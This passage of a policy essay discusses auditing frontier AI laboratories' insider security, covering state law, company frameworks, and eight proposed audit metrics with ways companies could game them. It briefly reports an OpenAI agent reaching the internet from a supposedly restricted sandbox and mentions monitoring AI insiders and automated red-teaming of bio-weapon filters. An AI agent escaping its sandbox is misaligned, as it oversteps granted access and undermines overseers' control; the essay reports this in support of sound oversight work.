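Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $3 million fine is less than 0.6% of annual revenue for any company large enough to need an audit, so bad publicity from the audit may worry such companies more.

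### The White House accord and NIST's overlays

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord could bring outside audits to these companies more than a year before Illinois requires them. But no law enforces it, so a company that broke its promise by skipping the audit might face only damage to its reputation.

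A more precise standard may come from NIST, whose catalogue of security controls is also the basis of the draft SL5 Standard. An overlay adapts that catalogue to a particular use. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned uses, including security for AI developers. The project has released only a concept paper and an outline on predictive AI, so an auditor can't yet test a laboratory against the developer overlay, which matters most here. NIST renamed the project in October because an executive order required agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

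### Which insiders the companies claim to stop

Anthropic has stated the clearest exclusion. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, its February 2026 risk report put "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, the protections it applies to its most powerful models. Stopping such insiders would take more investment than Anthropic had made by then. An employee working with a foreign intelligence service is the obvious example. By implication, the protections should stop an ordinary dishonest employee acting alone, though one with unusual access might also count as sophisticated.

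Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the general rules, and its Frontier Safety Roadmap adds dated goals. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. By July 2027 it wants to finish "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements. An auditor should ask which improvements Anthropic expects to miss, since those could include the hardest and most important.

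Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met its goals. In October it judged that it had "broadly achieved" a prototype of a highly secure research environment, though it had focused on how much the environment would reduce productivity and given less attention to the physical controls. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this qualification and for keeping an archive of its old goals.

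The names of goals can also be misleading. Anthropic reported in October that it had completed its "World-class internal red-teaming" goal early. The evidence was an automated system that attacked the filters meant to stop people from using Claude for biological weapons. It matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. This is an impressive result in model red-teaming, but it did not test the company's own security.

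OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules, doesn't specify which types of insider the company can or can't stop. It lists screening, regular training, monitoring for unusual activity, and approval by several people for access to weights. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, and calls for safeguards that withstand malicious insiders as well as outsiders. It doesn't specify how skilled or well resourced those attackers might be, so the claim is hard to test. The next version of the *Preparedness Framework* had not been published when eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* appeared in August 2026.

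*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* quotes the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, which describes safeguards for internal deployments in which a model might undermine human control. The quoted passage covers AI insiders but not which human insiders the company could stop. An auditor could ask all three companies whether their controls would stop an engineer with standing access who was working for a foreign state. Anthropic's answer, as of February 2026, was that its controls would not.

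OpenAI also points to two common certificates, SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001. For the first, an outside accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. The second covers how the company manages information security. Both are useful, but the company chooses which systems they cover, so an auditor should ask whether they include the research clusters and the sandboxes for model tests, where the trouble of 2026 started.

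### Eight checks

The eight figures below are a proposal. No law or standard requires all eight, and nobody has shown that laboratories with good figures lose fewer secrets.

| What to measure | Evidence that would satisfy an auditor | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|
| People and programs with standing access to weights | A list that the auditor draws from the access system, including administrators and AI agents | Removing names just before the audit, or letting several people share an account |
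| Time to revoke access | Times for every departure and transfer in the past year, including keys and automated jobs | Reporting only the average, or only the main account |
| Time to detect a red-team exercise | The testers' and defenders' logs, showing when a person acted | Warning the defenders, choosing a clumsy attack, or counting the software's alert as detection |
| Share of findings retested after deployment | A record of a failed attack on the live system, by someone who didn't write the fix | Merging several findings into one, or retesting only the easy repairs |
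| Age of open findings | The full list, with the date when anyone first reported each weakness | Closing old findings and reopening them with a new date, or relabelling them as accepted risks |
| Share of warnings answered by the deadline | The ombudsman's dates and a sample of the answers | Sending quick replies that settle nothing, or discouraging warnings |
| Copies of the weights with a known location | The auditor's own search of storage systems, compared with the company's register | Leaving backups, older versions or partners' servers out of the search |
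| Risky model tests with a verified sandbox | A dated check for every run, by someone who didn't build the sandbox | Classifying risky tests as routine, or changing the settings after the check |

An auditor can prevent some of this by choosing which dates to examine. If the company has to show who could reach the weights on four random days in the past year, removing names the week before the audit won't help. The logs must go back far enough and be hard to alter, so the auditor should check both first.

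The auditor should ask for the slowest case of revoking a leaver's access and the reason for it, because averages and medians can hide the most serious delays. Suppose 100 people leave in a year, and the laboratory revokes access within an hour for 99 of them but takes 60 days for the last. The average is about 15 hours and the median is at most an hour, even though one former employee could get in for two months.

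If the auditor can examine only some of the records, the sample size strongly affects the chance of finding a failure. If 5% of a laboratory's leavers keep some access by mistake, a random sample of 20 leavers has about a 64% chance of including at least one such case, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance.

Some figures need to be read in pairs. A fall in the age of open findings is good news if the share of findings retested stays high; otherwise, engineers may be closing findings without fixing the problems. If a laboratory answers every warning on time but received only four this year, down from 40 last year, the auditor should find out whether people have stopped trusting the reporting channel.

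*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests further evidence, such as how many people have each level of access, how many can use models with reduced safety filters, and how many have been flagged as possible insider risks. It also recommends that companies explain any evidence they leave out. Without an explanation, a regulator can't tell whether a company left out a figure because it was irrelevant or because it was embarrassing.

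### What an auditor cannot see

An auditor mostly sees what the company recorded. The audit will miss a thief who left no trace in the logs, and no log shows what an engineer remembers or tells a friend. The incident at Anthropic in January 2026 went unnoticed for about seven months, so if an auditor had asked for a list of incidents that spring, the company would have answered honestly and still left it out.

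Written controls can also differ from what happens in practice. In May 2026 OpenAI's framework described running models in sandboxes "with restricted egress by default", meaning with limited outgoing connections. That same month, an OpenAI team noticed an agent reaching the internet. The framework may have described OpenAI's policy accurately, but an auditor would have learned more by watching someone test a sandbox than by reading about it.

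Illinois lets a company require auditors to conduct their review on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. This is reasonable, since the notes could guide an attacker. But an auditor who can't keep notes will struggle to compare this year's answers with last year's. The company could store the notes in a locked system that only the auditor can open.

Records rarely show pressure from executives. If a manager tells an engineer to approve a test quickly, the file may show only the approval. Private interviews with junior staff could help, as long as the auditor chooses whom to interview. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who get deeper access than outside evaluators usually do, and promises a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support this. Embedded evaluators would see more of an ordinary working week, but after a year or two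 they might begin to think like their colleagues, as internal red teams do.

### Publishing evidence without helping attackers

Outsiders have good reason to want proof from a company that has had a serious breach, but the proof may help the next attacker. In the fictional exercise described earlier, an alert went unanswered for 11 hours on a Saturday. Publishing that detail would show attackers when to strike. Publishing a range for the number of people with standing access, such as "fewer than 50", would reveal much less.

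*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that companies send regulators their evidence on insiders in a separate confidential annex, because details of monitoring and vetting could help a dishonest employee. Anthropic leaves details of its current protections out of the public version of its roadmap for a similar reason, but gives the full version to all its full-time employees, including any who might be planning a theft. Staff need to know the goals to meet them, but probably not all of them need every detail.

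A laboratory could publish whether it met its target for each of the eight checks, then release exact detection times six months later, once it has fixed the causes. Regulators and the board would get the exact figures immediately. Only the auditor and the people fixing a weakness would have its description until the fix had passed a retest.

Companies will also be tempted to redact embarrassing facts by calling them dangerous. Illinois requires them to describe and justify each redaction, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow. But state officials receive the redacted report too, and the law doesn't clearly entitle them to the full one, so they may be unable to judge whether a justification is honest. The auditor, who has seen the full text, could state in the published copy whether each redaction hides something an attacker could use.
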